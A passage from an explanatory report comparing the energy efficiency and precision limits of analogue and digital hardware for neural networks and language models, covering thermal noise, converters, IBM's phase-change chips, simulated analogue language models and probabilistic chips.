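They checked the rule in simulations of ResNet50, a standard image-recognition network. With noise equivalent to an average of 4.3 bits, the network classified 71.2% of pictures correctly. When they removed the noise and rounded to the same number of bits, it scored 70.0%. The two scores matched less closely below four bits.

The table compares this minimum with the number of one-bit products in a digital multiplier.

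| Precision | Least energy to charge the capacitor | One-bit products in a digital multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| 2 bits | 0.0008 femtojoules | 4 |
| 4 bits | 0.013 femtojoules | 16 |
| 8 bits | 3.3 femtojoules | 64 |
| 12 bits | 830 femtojoules | 144 |
| 16 bits | 210,000 femtojoules | 256 |

Going from 4 bits to 8 multiplies the minimum energy of an analogue multiplication by 256 and the work of a digital one by four. Cressman and Sarpeshkar (2026), in *The Norton Theorem for Quantum Circuits and Systems*, calculate that a 16-bit analogue addition limited by thermal noise uses about 65,000 times as much energy as an 8-bit one, while the energy of a digital addition only doubles.

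Analogue computing would look much better if extra precision took little energy. Valiant (2023), in *Matrix Multiplication in Quadratic Time and Energy?*, describes an imaginary machine that multiplies matrices by pouring sand, water or light through branching tubes. He assumes that each extra bit of measurement accuracy takes the same small amount of energy, as when someone weighs an object against ever smaller reference weights. Under that assumption, the energy for multiplying two large matrices grows roughly with the square of their width, whereas the energy for the ordinary digital method grows with the cube. Valiant notes that the assumption fails near atomic scales, and the capacitor formula shows that it also fails for small electrical signals.

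In real circuits, an extra bit of accuracy doesn't always take four times the energy. In *Fundamental Limits on Energy-Delay-Accuracy of In-memory Architectures in Inference Applications*, Gonugondla, Sakr and colleagues (2020) modelled three kinds of circuit that compute inside ordinary memory arrays. Giving up one bit of accuracy cut the energy to a quarter in one kind and to half in the other two.

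### Counting the electrons

Cannell arrived at a similar minimum in *Brain Efficiency* by counting charge carriers, which are electrons in a chip and charged atoms in a brain. He estimated that an analogue multiplication with a true 8 bits of precision needs about 100,000 of them.

He treats each carrier as an unreliable switch. At the brain's signalling voltage of about 70 millivolts, heat makes at least 6% of the carriers go the wrong way. That is about 6,000 out of 100,000, but the number varies between attempts with a standard deviation of 75. By information theory's measure, this variation spreads the result over about 310 neighbouring values. Dividing the range of 100,000 by 310 gives about 320 distinguishable levels, slightly more than the 256 levels of an 8-bit number. Four times as many carriers would double the spread and quadruple the range, giving twice as many levels, or one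 more bit. The number of carriers therefore grows as roughly 4^*B*, as the capacitor's energy does.

At 0.1 electronvolts each, 100,000 carriers need 10,000 electronvolts, or about 1.6 femtojoules. The capacitor formula gives 3.3 femtojoules at 8 bits. The two estimates agree to within about a factor of two because they are different ways of calculating the effect of the same thermal noise.

At 1.6 femtojoules each, 10¹⁴ synaptic operations a second would use 0.16 watts, less than 1% of the brain's power. Cannell's own range is 0.1 to 1 watt. He also noted that 100,000 carriers is close to the number of charged atoms that cross a neuron's membrane when a typical synapse fires. This match depends on assuming 8 bits of precision, which weakens it as evidence. Cannell cites direct measurements of about 5 bits for synapses in the hippocampus, a region involved in memory, and a 5-bit synapse would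 need only about 1,000 carriers. He argued that the most precise synapses would still account for most of the energy.

He chose 8 bits partly because he thought digital multipliers start to use less energy than analogue ones near that precision, even when both kinds of circuit run at their physical minimum. The forecast of the digital ceiling described earlier supports this view. Its central figure, scaled to 8 bits, is about 0.85 femtojoules per operation, so an ideal digital chip and an ideal analogue one would use similar amounts of energy.

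### Converters

Neither estimate includes the analogue-to-digital converter, the circuit that turns the result back into bits. *Compute SNR-Optimal Analog-to-Digital Converters for Analog In-Memory Computing* (Kavishwar and Shanbhag, 2025) reports that converters use up to 60% of the energy in the best recent analogue in-memory chips.

The usual design finds its answer by a kind of binary search. It compares the signal with the middle of the range, then with the middle of whichever half contains the signal, and so on, gaining one bit from each comparison. Murmann (2021), in *Mixed-Signal Computing for Deep Neural Network Inference*, fitted a simple formula to the measured energy of published converters:

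*E* = *k*₁*b* + *k*₂4^*b*

where *b* is the converter's precision in bits, *k*₁ is 100 femtojoules and *k*₂ is 0.001 femtojoules. The first term covers the comparisons, and the second covers the cost of keeping thermal noise low enough. At 8 bits, a conversion takes about 870 femtojoules, nearly all of it for the comparisons. The two terms are about equal at 10 bits. At 12 bits a conversion takes about 18,000 femtojoules, and noise accounts for more than nine-tenths of it.

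A resistor grid converts only the total of each column, so if 256 rows feed each column, one conversion covers 256 multiply-accumulates. But to record every possible sum exactly, the converter needs as many bits as the input and the weight combined, plus log₂*N* more for *N* products. With 4-bit inputs, 4-bit weights and 256 rows, that is 16 bits.

Much of that precision would be wasted. The largest possible sum grows in proportion to *N*, but a typical sum grows only with the square root of *N* when positive and negative products partly cancel. Gonugondla and colleagues recommend setting the converter's range to four standard deviations either side of the average and clipping the very few sums that fall outside it. In their example with 7-bit inputs and weights, an exact sum needed 16 to 20 bits, but 8 bits with clipping kept the rounding error acceptably low however many products they added.

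Clipping helps less when the signal is small. In the capacitor array that Murmann analysed, the shared wire settles at the average of the products, and the spread of that average shrinks as the number of rows grows. The converter must then measure a smaller voltage to the same relative accuracy. Murmann estimated that with 1,152 rows, the converter needs about 5 more bits than the inputs have. Amplifying the signal first wouldn't help, because the amplifier would use nearly as much power as the converter.

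With his settings, the converter's share of the energy for each multiply-accumulate simplifies to

*k*₁*b*/*N* + *k*₂4^*B*

where *B* is the precision of the inputs and weights. Adding rows shrinks the first term but has no effect on the second. At 4 bits, the converter's share falls from about 62 femtojoules with 9 rows to 3.4 with 256 and 1.0 with 1,152, and could in principle fall to 0.26. At 8 bits it can never fall below about 66 femtojoules, which is the 256-fold penalty again.

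### Where digital circuits take over

Murmann's formulas also cover the capacitors and logic gates inside each cell. The table applies them to 1,152 rows on a chip made with a 28-nanometre process, and gives the results in femtojoules per multiply-accumulate. He gives 75 femtojoules for a 16-bit digital multiply-accumulate in the same process, and the last column scales that figure down in proportion to the square of the number of bits.

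| Bits in inputs and weights | Converter | Rest of the analogue cell | Analogue total | Digital arithmetic alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| 4 | 1.0 | 2.7 | 3.8 | 4.7 |
| 6 | 5.1 | 6.1 | 11 | 11 |
| 8 | 67 | 11 | 78 | 19 |

Counting only the arithmetic, the analogue array never uses much less energy than the digital circuit. It uses about a fifth less at 4 bits, the same amount at 6 and four times as much at 8. At one or two bits, the digital circuit is so simple that an analogue one can save little energy. Murmann reached the same conclusion about networks with one-bit weights and activations, for which well-designed digital chips come close to the best analogue ones.

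The analogue array does better against a whole digital accelerator, because its weights stay in place. Murmann put conventional digital designs at 150 to 200 femtojoules per 8-bit multiply-accumulate, including their small local memories. By this measure, the analogue array uses at most half as much energy at 8 bits. At 4 bits it would use less than a tenth as much, if the digital figure fell fourfold. These figures leave out the energy for fetching inputs from the chip's larger memory. Digital chips that compute inside their memory would narrow the gap, so the right comparison lies somewhere between the two. Murmann concluded that analogue would struggle above 6 or 7 bits, and that even a 5- to 10-fold advantage in a realistic system would require attention to every part of the design.

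Other published estimates of the crossover are close to this. Huang, Sorger and colleagues (2021), in *Prospects and applications of photonic neural networks*, report a 2017 estimate by Kwabena Boahen, a designer of brain-like chips at Stanford, that digital becomes more efficient above a signal-to-noise ratio of about 10⁴. If that is a ratio of powers, which is the usual convention, it corresponds to between 6 and 7 bits. (A ratio of voltages would mean about 13 bits, far from the other estimates.) The reasoning is that a digital circuit uses a large fixed amount of energy to be reliable, after which extra bits take little more. An analogue circuit avoids that fixed energy use, and a good design can come within a factor of ten of the thermal minimum, but its energy use rises steeply with every extra bit.

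Sarpeshkar made the same argument in 1998 when he recommended mixing analogue and digital computation. The crossover curve that Cressman and Sarpeshkar reproduce shows power in arbitrary units, so it gives the shape of the trade-off but not the number of bits at which the crossover occurs. It also shows that extra power can't overcome the limit that 1/*f* noise, a slow random drift in transistors, places on an analogue circuit's accuracy. Raising that limit requires a larger circuit.

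Given thermal noise and converter overhead, analogue circuits therefore have the advantage between about 3 and 6 bits of precision. The range extends to about 8 bits if the competing digital hardware still has to move its weights, and the advantage is largest when hundreds of rows share a converter.

### The precision language models need

Weights already fall within that range, since both Rubin and the Taalas chip can use 3-bit weights. BitNet b1.58 2B4T, a small language model that Microsoft released in 2025, goes further by limiting most weights to three values, −1, 0 and 1.

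Activations, the numbers that pass from layer to layer, are harder to reduce to a few bits than weights are, and BitNet keeps them at 8 bits. They matter more to an analogue chip because they determine how precise its converters must be. Murmann left weight errors out of his converter calculation on the grounds that training can compensate for them.

Some digital systems use 4 bits for both weights and activations. In 2025 Nvidia published a version of the language model DeepSeek R1 that does this, and reported only small losses on its tests. But the 4-bit numbers in such models are usually floating-point, and small groups of them share a scale factor, so the same 16 codes can represent small numbers in one group and large ones in another.

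Scale factors matter because a few activations in a language model are far larger than the rest. *Investigating Energy Bounds of Analog Compute-in-Memory with Local Normalization* (Rojkov, Ranjan and colleagues, 2026) models activations as a bell curve plus 1% of outliers, which can be up to 50 times as large as the edge of the curve. If the ordinary values lie between −1 and 1 and the outliers reach 50, the sixteen levels of a 4-bit scale spread evenly from −50 to 50 would be more than 6 apart, and nearly all the ordinary values would round to the same one or two levels. Representing the ordinary values as finely as a 4-bit scale covering only −1 to 1 would take 800 levels, or almost 10 bits.

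A digital chip can multiply the significant digits of numbers with little hardware and handle their scales separately. A conventional analogue column has to put all its inputs on one scale before adding them, so outliers raise the precision needed from both the converters and the circuits that supply the inputs. A model that runs well on a GPU at 4 bits may therefore need much higher precision on an analogue chip.

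Rojkov and colleagues propose a cell that lowers the precision required of the converter. It passes each product through an adjustable capacitor, which scales it before the column adds it up, while digital circuits keep track of the scales. They calculate that this saves at least 1.5 bits, and more than 6 bits with outliers like those in language models. The extra stage makes the capacitors in each cell 2.6 times as large, compared with 16 times for the conventional way of gaining the same range. So far they have simulated the layout of a single cell and modelled the energy use of a whole array.

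Training needs more precision than inference. Murmann estimated that it needs 8-bit floating-point numbers or better, and Cannell cited research suggesting 5 to 8 bits per weight. Nvidia researchers reported in 2025 that they trained a 12-billion-weight model largely in a 4-bit format and matched an 8-bit version. They still kept a more precise copy of the weights to add up the many small changes made during training.

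### What could move the crossover

Designers can get more precision by dividing a number among several imprecise circuits, a method Cressman and Sarpeshkar call a collective analogue strategy. Their example is a machine that signals when it has counted 4,096 pulses. A digital counter needs twelve one-bit units to do this. A single capacitor could do it by adding a little charge for each pulse, but it would need 12 bits of precision. Three capacitors with 4 bits of precision each can also do it, if each one empties after 16 pulses and passes one pulse to the next. If thermal noise sets the size of the capacitors, the three together need about 22,000 times less capacitance than the single one. Passing on a pulse also cleans up the signal, much as a digital gate does.

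Many in-memory chips do something similar by processing one bit of the input and one bit of the weight at a time. Each column then only has to count the cells that produced a 1, and digital circuits combine the counts. But a 4-bit multiplication takes 16 steps and an 8-bit one takes 64, so the energy grows with the square of the number of bits, as it does in a digital multiplier. Murmann pointed to a chip whose efficiency fell in this way, and doubted that a version made with a newer process would beat the best digital design at 8 bits.

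Counting cells allows a better choice of converter settings because the ideal result is always a whole number. Kavishwar and Shanbhag wrote an algorithm that lines up the converter's thresholds with the most likely counts instead of treating the signal as a smooth bell curve. In simulations of a column that adds 256 one-bit products, the algorithm needed 3 fewer bits than earlier methods and was more accurate. By Murmann's formula, going from 8 bits to 5 would cut the converter's energy by about 40%. In a converter limited by noise, the same change would cut energy by a factor of up to 64.

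Another option is to use high precision only in the parts of a network that need it. An analogue chip can reduce noise by repeating a calculation and averaging the results. Four repeats, for example, halve the noise. Garg and colleagues used this method to give each layer of a network its own precision. In their simulations, this cut energy use by up to 89% for image networks but only 24% for BERT, an early language model. They also simulated an optical multiplier whose only noise came from light arriving as discrete photons, and found that BERT could run on 0.0016 femtojoules per multiply-accumulate with less than a 2% loss of accuracy. That figure excludes optical losses, memory and data movement, so it covers only the energy needed to keep the noise low enough.

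Errors may also build up less from layer to layer than a simple calculation suggests. Huang and colleagues describe studies in which the connections between neurons almost entirely cancelled noise that was independent in each neuron. The cancellation works by averaging, so it doesn't remove errors that affect many neurons in the same direction. Some of those studies found that a network's nonlinear steps can reduce this shared noise too.

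Progress in chipmaking may not help analogue circuits much. Smaller transistors run at lower voltages, which leaves a smaller range for the signal, and they differ more from one another. Gonugondla and colleagues projected their designs from 65 nanometres down to 7. In the two that draw current directly from standard memory cells, the best achievable accuracy fell as the transistors shrank. Those designs also used more energy at 11 and 7 nanometres than at 22 for the same accuracy. Their third design, which stores its signals on capacitors, is less affected because capacitors match one another to within about 1%, whereas the currents in the memory cells they modelled varied by 8% to 25%.

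## What analogue chips have achieved on neural networks

Engineers have built analogue chips that run small neural networks almost as accurately as digital hardware. For modern language models, most results come from simulations that include errors measured on real devices. Many of the energy figures combine measurements with estimates for parts that nobody has built.

### IBM's speech-recognition chip

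*An analog-AI chip for energy-efficient speech recognition and transcription* (Ambrogio, Narayanan and colleagues, 2023) describes an IBM chip that stores weights in phase-change memory. Each memory cell contains a material that conducts well when its atoms form a regular crystal and badly when they are jumbled. Pulses of current heat the cell and change how much of the material is jumbled, which sets the cell's conductance.

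The chip has 34 grids of 512 by 2,048 cells, about 35 million in all. It represents each input by the length of a pulse, and a capacitor at the end of each column collects the charge. A grid can send its result to the next grid as another timed pulse, so the chip needs fewer conversions into bits.

In the easier of two tests, the chip sorted recordings of spoken words into 12 classes. After a computer had prepared the audio, the chip ran the whole network and classified 86.14% of the recordings correctly, compared with 86.75% for the same network in software. The harder test was to transcribe speech with a standard network of 45 million weights. This required more than 140 million cells spread over five chips. The analogue version got 9.26% of words wrong, compared with 7.45% for the digital original.

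The researchers used the five chips one at a time, running every recording through the first, saving the results and feeding them into the second, and so on. An ordinary computer did the remaining digital steps, including a small final layer that was too sensitive to errors to run on the analogue grids. The grids still did about 99% of the operations, because nearly all the work in this recurrent network is multiplication by fixed weights. Transformers have replaced this older design in language models. An IBM team that included some of the same researchers has since run ALBERT, a small transformer, on a 14-nanometre analogue chip.

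### Variation, drift and wear

The grid's arithmetic is only as accurate as its conductances. In *Memristor Technologies for Dynamic Vision Sensors*, Sadoun, Farsa and colleagues (2026) report that resistance typically varies by 5% to 30% between devices and from one write to the next. Engineers reduce this variation by writing each cell, reading it back and adjusting it until it is close enough to the target. A small error remains, and on some chips this programming error is the largest source of noise.

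Calibration corrects the errors that stay the same from one calculation to the next. The operator feeds in known inputs, measures each column's output, and sets digital circuits to apply a fixed scale and offset to it from then on. Ambrogio and colleagues dealt with one such error inside the chip. Their readout circuits treated positive and negative currents slightly differently, so for sensitive layers they stored both each weight *w* and its opposite, −*w*. They then multiplied the input *x* by *w* and −*x* by −*w*. Adding the two products strengthens the signal and cancels the asymmetry, but this takes twice as many cells.

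Phase-change cells also lose conductance after programming, because the jumbled atoms slowly settle. Engineers usually model this drift as

*G*(*t*) = *G*₀ (*t*/*t*₀)^(−ν)

where *G*₀ is the conductance at time *t*₀ and ν is often about 0.05. With that value, a cell first read after one second would lose about 43% of its conductance in a day and 49% in a week. Most of the loss comes early, so waiting before calibrating helps.

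Drift that affects all cells equally is easy to correct. In the small grid described earlier, column A's total of 5 came from 2 in the first cell and 3 in the second. If both cells fall to 90% of their conductance, the total becomes 4.5, and dividing by 0.9 restores it to 5. If the first falls to 88% and the second to 92%, the total becomes 4.52, and the same correction gives 5.02. The leftover error comes from cells drifting at different rates, and no single correction to the output removes it. Drift had little effect in IBM's speech test, where the word error rate rose by only 0.4 percentage points after more than a week without recalibration or reprogramming.

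Wear limits how many times a chip can rewrite its cells. Sadoun and colleagues give 10⁶ to 10⁹ writes for typical metal-oxide cells, although some advanced devices have exceeded 10¹². That is enough for weights that change once a month. Attention wears cells out much faster because the chip must store new values for every token. Suppose a chip keeps the last 1,024 tokens and generates 17,000 tokens a second, the speed Taalas reported for its digital chip. It would rewrite each cell about 17 times a second, and a typical cell would last between 17 hours and two years. Careful programming takes several pulses per write, which would shorten the cell's life further.

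Training on the grid would wear the cells too. Li, Wu and Chen (2026), in *Robust Parameter-Efficient LLM Adaptation on Analog Hardware*, leave a language model's original weights unchanged and train a small set of additional ones. They also accumulate small changes until the total is large enough for a cell to store, which reduces the number of writes. The method improved language models of up to 8 billion weights under noisy analogue multiplication, but it only adapts models already trained on digital machines.

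### Language models on simulated arrays

Noise-aware training handles the errors that calibration can't remove. The developer adds random errors to the weights every time the network makes a prediction, so the network learns settings that still work when the weights are slightly wrong. The developer doesn't need to know the flaws of any particular chip, which avoids some of the mortality problem that Hinton described.

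Büchel, Chalas and colleagues at IBM and ETH Zurich applied this to language models in *Analog Foundation Models* (2025). They simulated the programming errors of IBM's 64-core phase-change chip. The real chip had captioned pictures with a recurrent network at 9.76 trillion operations per joule, according to *Resistive Switching Devices for Neuromorphic Computing*. In the simulation, analogue arrays multiplied by the fixed weights, and digital circuits did the attention calculations at 16 bits.

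The main model tested was Phi-3-mini, a Microsoft language model with 3.8 billion weights. It averaged 70.0% across nine tests on digital hardware and 62.0% with simulated analogue errors. Noise-aware training raised the analogue score to 66.2%. On school mathematics problems, which take several steps, the score fell further, from 79.9% to 58.5%, and training raised it only to 71.4%. This fits the earlier concern that small errors do more damage in long tasks than in single decisions.

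The training used 20 billion tokens of text generated by the model itself and took 96 older Nvidia GPUs about 230 hours. That is less than 1% of the tokens in the original training run, but still too expensive for many research groups. Büchel and colleagues found that limiting the size of the largest weights helped more than adding noise. The largest weight in a column determines how the others map onto the available conductances. If the largest is 1.0, a weight of 0.1 uses a tenth of the range. Capping the largest at 0.5 lets the same weight use a fifth, which halves the background noise relative to that weight.

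They also ran the trained model with 4-bit weights and no analogue errors, as a digital chip would, and it scored 66.6%. Analogue errors therefore did about as much harm as rounding to 4 bits, so the natural competitor for these arrays is a digital chip that uses 4-bit weights.

Retraining may not be necessary. *Enabling Retraining-Free Accurate Inference in Analog Compute in Memory Accelerators* (Karfakis and Gupta, 2026) rewrites existing models' calculations in a form that analogue errors damage less. For example, if four columns produce totals of 8, 0, 0 and 0 and share one converter range, that range has to reach 8. Multiplying the totals by a suitable grid of +½ and −½ values turns them into 4, 4, 4 and 4, which halves the peak. Digital circuits can reverse this step exactly with simple additions. The developer can also combine the grid with the weights before programming them, so the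 array applies it during its normal multiplication.

A second rotation, applied to the inputs, spreads out the largest weights, which reduces the effect of programming errors and drift. Karfakis and Gupta also subtract the average input before the analogue calculation and add its known contribution back afterwards. All of this adds less than 1% to the number of operations.

The largest model tested was Microsoft's Phi-4, which has 14 billion weights. One day after programming on a simulated resistive-memory array with 6-bit converters, the original model's average score had fallen from 74.4% to 27.0%, while the rotated version scored 72.2%. Rotation generally recovered more of the accuracy in larger models than in smaller ones, which is encouraging because general AI might need large models.

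The next table compares retraining with rotation on four multiple-choice tests, using simulated phase-change errors. The digital column is the average of Büchel and colleagues' scores on the same four tests.

| Model | Digital | Analogue, no preparation | Analogue, noise-aware training | Analogue, rotation only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini (3.8 billion weights) | 82.1% | 72.9% | 79.7% | 78.4% |
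| Llama 3.2 1B (about 1 billion weights) | 50.2% | 36.4% | 45.5% | 42.8% |

Rotation recovers much of what noise-aware training does, without the 20 billion tokens. It also worked well under drift. Karfakis and Gupta simulated programming and calibrating the arrays once, then reading them for up to five days, and their image-recognition models lost at most 1.7 percentage points. But their language tests were all multiple-choice, so they don't show how a rotated model would do on multi-step mathematics, where Phi-3-mini's performance fell most.

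Another approach leaves the analogue weights unchanged and trains a small correction. In *Efficient transformer adaptation for analog in-memory computing via low-rank adapters* (2024), this raised an 8-billion-weight Llama model's reasoning score under hardware noise from 38.0% to 70.7%, still about 15 points behind the digital version. The two rotated models of similar or larger size, Qwen3-8B and Phi-4, came within 4 points of their digital scores with 6- and 8-bit converters, although they took different tests from the Llama model.

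### Attention on cells that forget

All these language-model studies compute attention with digital circuits. *Analog In-Memory Computing Attention Mechanism for Fast and Energy-Efficient Large Language Models* (Leroux, Manea and colleagues, 2024; published in Nature Computational Science in 2025) describes an analogue circuit for attention itself. The circuit uses gain cells, which store each value as charge on a small capacitor. A separate transistor reads the charge without using it up. Writing to a gain cell is fast and takes little energy, and the cell wears out more slowly than resistive memory.

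Attention compares a query from the newest token with a key from each earlier one, then uses the match scores to combine those tokens' values. In this design, one gain-cell array stores the keys and a second stores the values. The first array produces the match scores as timed pulses, which go into the second array without being converted to bits. The design keeps the most recent 1,024 tokens, overwriting the oldest when a new one arrives. It stores each number at only 3 bits and replaces softmax, the function that normally turns match scores into proportions, with a simpler one that sets negative scores to zero.

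The researchers simulated the circuits and adapted GPT-2, a language model OpenAI released in 2019, to the circuits' limitations. They report that the adapted model was about as accurate as the original, and that the circuits would compute attention with up to 100,000 times less energy and up to 100 times less delay than a GPU.

Leakage is a practical difficulty because each cell must hold its value while the model generates the next 1,024 tokens, and the silicon version loses most of its charge in about 5 milliseconds. Unless the cells were refreshed, the whole model would have to generate about 200,000 tokens a second, roughly 12 times the speed Taalas reported. Cells made with oxide semiconductors leak much less and can hold a value for up to several seconds, which would be long enough at a few hundred tokens a second.

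The saving on a complete model would also be far smaller than 100,000-fold. Leroux and colleagues note that the key-value cache of Mistral 7B, a language model with about 7 billion weights, takes up about 8 gigabits. Reading it from an H100's memory would take about 0.09 joules per token. Fetching the model's weights would take about 1.3 joules, or 0.13 if batching cut it to a tenth, as in Vartziotis and colleagues' estimate for a larger model. With that batching, eliminating the cache reads would save about 40% of the energy used to read memory.

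### Peking University's precise solver

Analogue chips can be precise if they check their results. In October 2025 Zhong Sun and colleagues at Peking University reported in Nature Electronics that resistive-memory chips had solved matrix equations with 24-bit precision, even though each cell stored only 3 bits. They demonstrated the method on 16 by 16 matrices and used it to separate the signals that reach a radio mast with many antennas. They project that it could reach 1,000 times the throughput and 100 times the energy efficiency of digital processors at the same precision.

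Solvers of this kind rely on two techniques, according to Ulmann and colleagues, whose co-authors include Sun. One is bit slicing, which spreads the digits of each number over several cells. A 24-bit number takes eight 3-bit cells. The other is iterative refinement, which repeatedly corrects a rough answer. Suppose the problem is 3*x* = 6 and the analogue solver's answers are always 10% too low:

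| Round | Amount still to explain | Solver's answer | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| 2 | 6 − 3 × 1.8 = 0.6 | 0.18 | 1.98 |
| 3 | 6 − 3 × 1.98 = 0.06 | 0.018 | 1.998 |

Each round cuts the error to a tenth, so about seven rounds would reach 24-bit precision. Each round also needs an accurate multiplication to check how far the current solution is from satisfying the equations. This is worthwhile because multiplying by a large matrix takes far less work than solving the equations.

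Neural networks don't benefit in the same way. A language model in use mostly multiplies by its weights, and it has no equation to check a rough product against. Bit slicing can make the products themselves more precise, but the extra work grows much as it does in a digital multiplier. The Peking result is strong evidence that imprecise cells can support precise scientific computing, but much weaker evidence that they would reduce the energy a language model needs.

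### How 128 against 5 arises

Comparisons between analogue and digital circuits can change enormously with the choice of digital circuit. *IMC-CLINIC* (Chen, Chen and Verma, 2026) gives 128 trillion 8-bit operations per joule (equivalently, per second per watt) for an analogue array and 5 trillion for a digital circuit. Naveen Verma co-founded EnCharge, a start-up that sells analogue chips, and all three authors work there or at Princeton University. The array stores weights in ordinary digital memory cells and adds the products as charge on metal capacitors, which match one another so closely that the converters become the main source of error.

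The 128 comes from an array built in 2024, which was measured at 8,161 trillion one-bit operations per joule. An 8-bit multiplication takes 64 one-bit products, and dividing by 64 gives about 128 trillion. The 5 comes from a digital multiplier published in 2018, which uses 0.39 picojoules per 8-bit multiply-accumulate. Chen and colleagues count each multiply-accumulate as two operations, which gives 5.1 trillion operations per joule. Both circuits ran at 0.8 volts and were made with similar 28-nanometre processes, so there is some basis for comparing them.

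Several other digital circuits would have been reasonable choices. The 2018 multiplier uses 0.088 picojoules at 0.4 volts, though it then runs at only 40 megahertz. Hidehiro Fujiwara and colleagues reported a digital in-memory array in 2024 that does 32.5 trillion 12-bit operations per joule on a 3-nanometre process. Murmann's figure for 28-nanometre digital arithmetic is also lower than the 2018 circuit's. The table's 8-bit figures for the last two assume that energy grows with the square of the number of bits and that all the sources count operations the same way.

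| Digital circuit | Trillion 8-bit operations per joule | Advantage of the 128 array |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 multiplier at 0.8 volts | 5.1 | 25 times |
| The same multiplier at 0.4 volts | 23 | 5.6 times |
| 2024 digital in-memory array, 3 nanometres | 73 | 1.7 times |
| Murmann's 28-nanometre arithmetic | 107 | 1.2 times |

Fujiwara's circuit benefits from a much newer process, but a customer choosing between chips would have that option too, and analogue circuits gain less from newer processes. Murmann's figure covers only arithmetic, while the analogue array also avoids moving its weights. On these numbers, the analogue array is still ahead in every comparison, by a margin that ranges from trivial to large.

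The comparison also leaves out accuracy. Chen and colleagues simulated language models on analogue arrays with 9-bit converters, which introduce errors that a digital 8-bit multiplier avoids. The arrays handle each 8-bit number as two 4-bit slices. Llama 3.1 8B averaged 71.6% on seven tests at 16 bits and 39.7% on the simulated arrays. They raised the analogue score to 64.6% by choosing how far to clip the largest weights and activations so that the converters lost less detail.

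### From one array to a whole system

An array is only one part of a computer. Data has to travel between arrays, some arrays sit partly empty, and digital circuits do everything the arrays can't. IBM's speech chip shows how quickly these reduce the headline efficiency:

| What the figure covers | Trillion operations per joule | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| One grid at its peak | 20.0 | Measured |
| The most efficient of the five chips | 12.4 | Measured |
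| All five chips on the speech task | 7.09 | Measured |
| The five chips plus digital circuits | 6.94 | Digital part simulated |

The digital circuits hardly change the result because the speech network needs 325 analogue operations for every digital one, but a transformer needs much more digital computation for attention. Ambrogio and colleagues could have raised the best chip's efficiency from 12.4 to 15.4 trillion operations per second per watt by halving the length of the input pulses, but this would have raised the word error rate by about one percentage point.

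Suppose matrix products take 80% of a system's energy, including the energy to fetch the weights. Even if analogue arrays used no energy, the other 20% would remain, so the system's energy use could fall at most fivefold. It would fall 4.3-fold if the arrays were 25 times as efficient as the digital circuits they replaced, and 1.5-fold if they were 1.7 times as efficient.

Even the fivefold ceiling assumes that the weights stay in the arrays. Chen and colleagues accept that modern language models are too large to fit in the arrays of chips like theirs, which must keep loading weights from other memory. On Vartziotis and colleagues' figures, which already allow for batching, arithmetic that used no energy would then save only about 14% of the total. Chen and colleagues expect analogue arrays to help most in accelerators that already reuse their data well, and when a system reads long prompts,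 because it can then use each loaded weight for many tokens.

EnCharge's first product, the EN100, announced in 2025 for laptops and workstations, is limited by how fast it can read memory. The workstation card has up to 128 gigabytes of memory, which it reads at 272 gigabytes a second, and performs about 1,000 trillion operations a second. With Llama 3 70B stored at 8 bits, reading the weights once would take about 0.26 seconds, while the arithmetic for one token would take about 0.14 milliseconds. Faster arithmetic would therefore do almost nothing to speed up an answer for a single user. A prompt of 1,000 tokens would keep the analogue arrays much busier, because the card could process many tokens each time it read the weights.

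Projections for complete systems are far more optimistic. Karfakis and Gupta cite a study by IBM researchers that predicted 40 to 140 times the energy efficiency of Nvidia's A100 for models that fit on the arrays. A 40-fold saving requires the whole analogue system, including attention, communication and conversion, to use no more than 2.5% of the GPU's energy. The A100 dates from 2020 and does about 1.6 trillion 8-bit operations per joule at its peak, while Rubin does 7.6 trillion. If the projection scaled with peak efficiency, the advantage over Rubin would be about 8 to 29 times. Büchel and colleagues cite a simulation of dense three-dimensional memory that predicted savings of up to a thousandfold on mixture-of-experts models.

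The efficiency of real chips is much closer to that of today's digital hardware. Ambrogio and colleagues at IBM estimated that a system using their chips would process speech 14 times as efficiently as the best entry at the time in MLPerf, a standard set of AI speed and efficiency tests. Both figures are for the same task, which makes the comparison more useful than a ratio of peak ratings. But MLPerf's power figures cover an entire server, while IBM's estimate covers the chips and their added digital circuits. The competing entry was also from 2023 or earlier. IBM's figure of 6.94 trillion operations per joule is about 2.4 times the H100's peak of 2.9, slightly below Rubin's peak and well below the MI455X's 11.8. However, IBM used a 14-nanometre process, which is much older than those used for the GPUs, and its figure is for a real task, while the GPU figures are peaks.

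The EN100 gives the best whole-product comparison with current digital chips. EnCharge rates the laptop version at more than 200 trillion operations a second on 8.25 watts, or about 24 trillion per joule. If those are 8-bit operations, it is about twice as efficient as the MI455X and three times as efficient as Rubin. All three figures are based on the makers' peak ratings. The GPUs also use part of their power for memory that is many times faster, which a model too large for the EN100's arrays would need.

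## Whether probabilistic and oscillator chips can save a thousandfold

Analogue arrays use less energy than digital circuits to multiply matrices, but so far whole products that use them are only about two or three times more energy-efficient. Extropic, founded by Guillaume Verdon, and Unconventional AI, founded by Naveen Rao, hope to save far more by avoiding matrix multiplication. Extropic estimates that its probabilistic chips could generate small images with about one ten-thousandth of the energy a GPU uses. Unconventional AI aims to cut energy use a thousandfold with circuits that oscillate. Neither company has yet shown a working chip large enough to test its figure.

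### Sampling from an energy function

Extropic's chips run energy-based models. Such a model gives every possible pattern of its variables a score, called an energy, and produces low-energy patterns more often than high-energy ones. (This energy is a number in the model and has nothing to do with electricity.) For a network of p-bits, the energy of a pattern is

*E* = −(Σ *J*ᵢⱼ*x*ᵢ*x*ⱼ + Σ *h*ᵢ*x*ᵢ)

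Each *x* is the state of one p-bit, written as −1 or +1 instead of 0 or 1. *J*ᵢⱼ is the weight on the connection between p-bits *i* and *j*, and *h*ᵢ is a bias that pushes p-bit *i* towards one state. The first sum counts each connected pair once. The chance of a pattern is proportional to e^(−*E*).

Two p-bits with a weight of 0.5 between them and no biases have an energy of −0.5 when they agree and +0.5 when they disagree. Dividing each pattern's e^(−*E*) by the sum for all four patterns gives each agreeing pattern a probability of 36.6% and each disagreeing one 13.4%. This calculation is infeasible for a useful network, because 4,900 p-bits have about 10¹⁴⁷⁵ patterns.

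Gibbs sampling avoids it by updating one p-bit at a time, using only the current states of its neighbours. The chance that the p-bit becomes +1 is 1/(1 + e^(−*I*)), as before, with an input of

*I* = 2(Σ *J*ᵢⱼ*x*ⱼ + *h*ᵢ)

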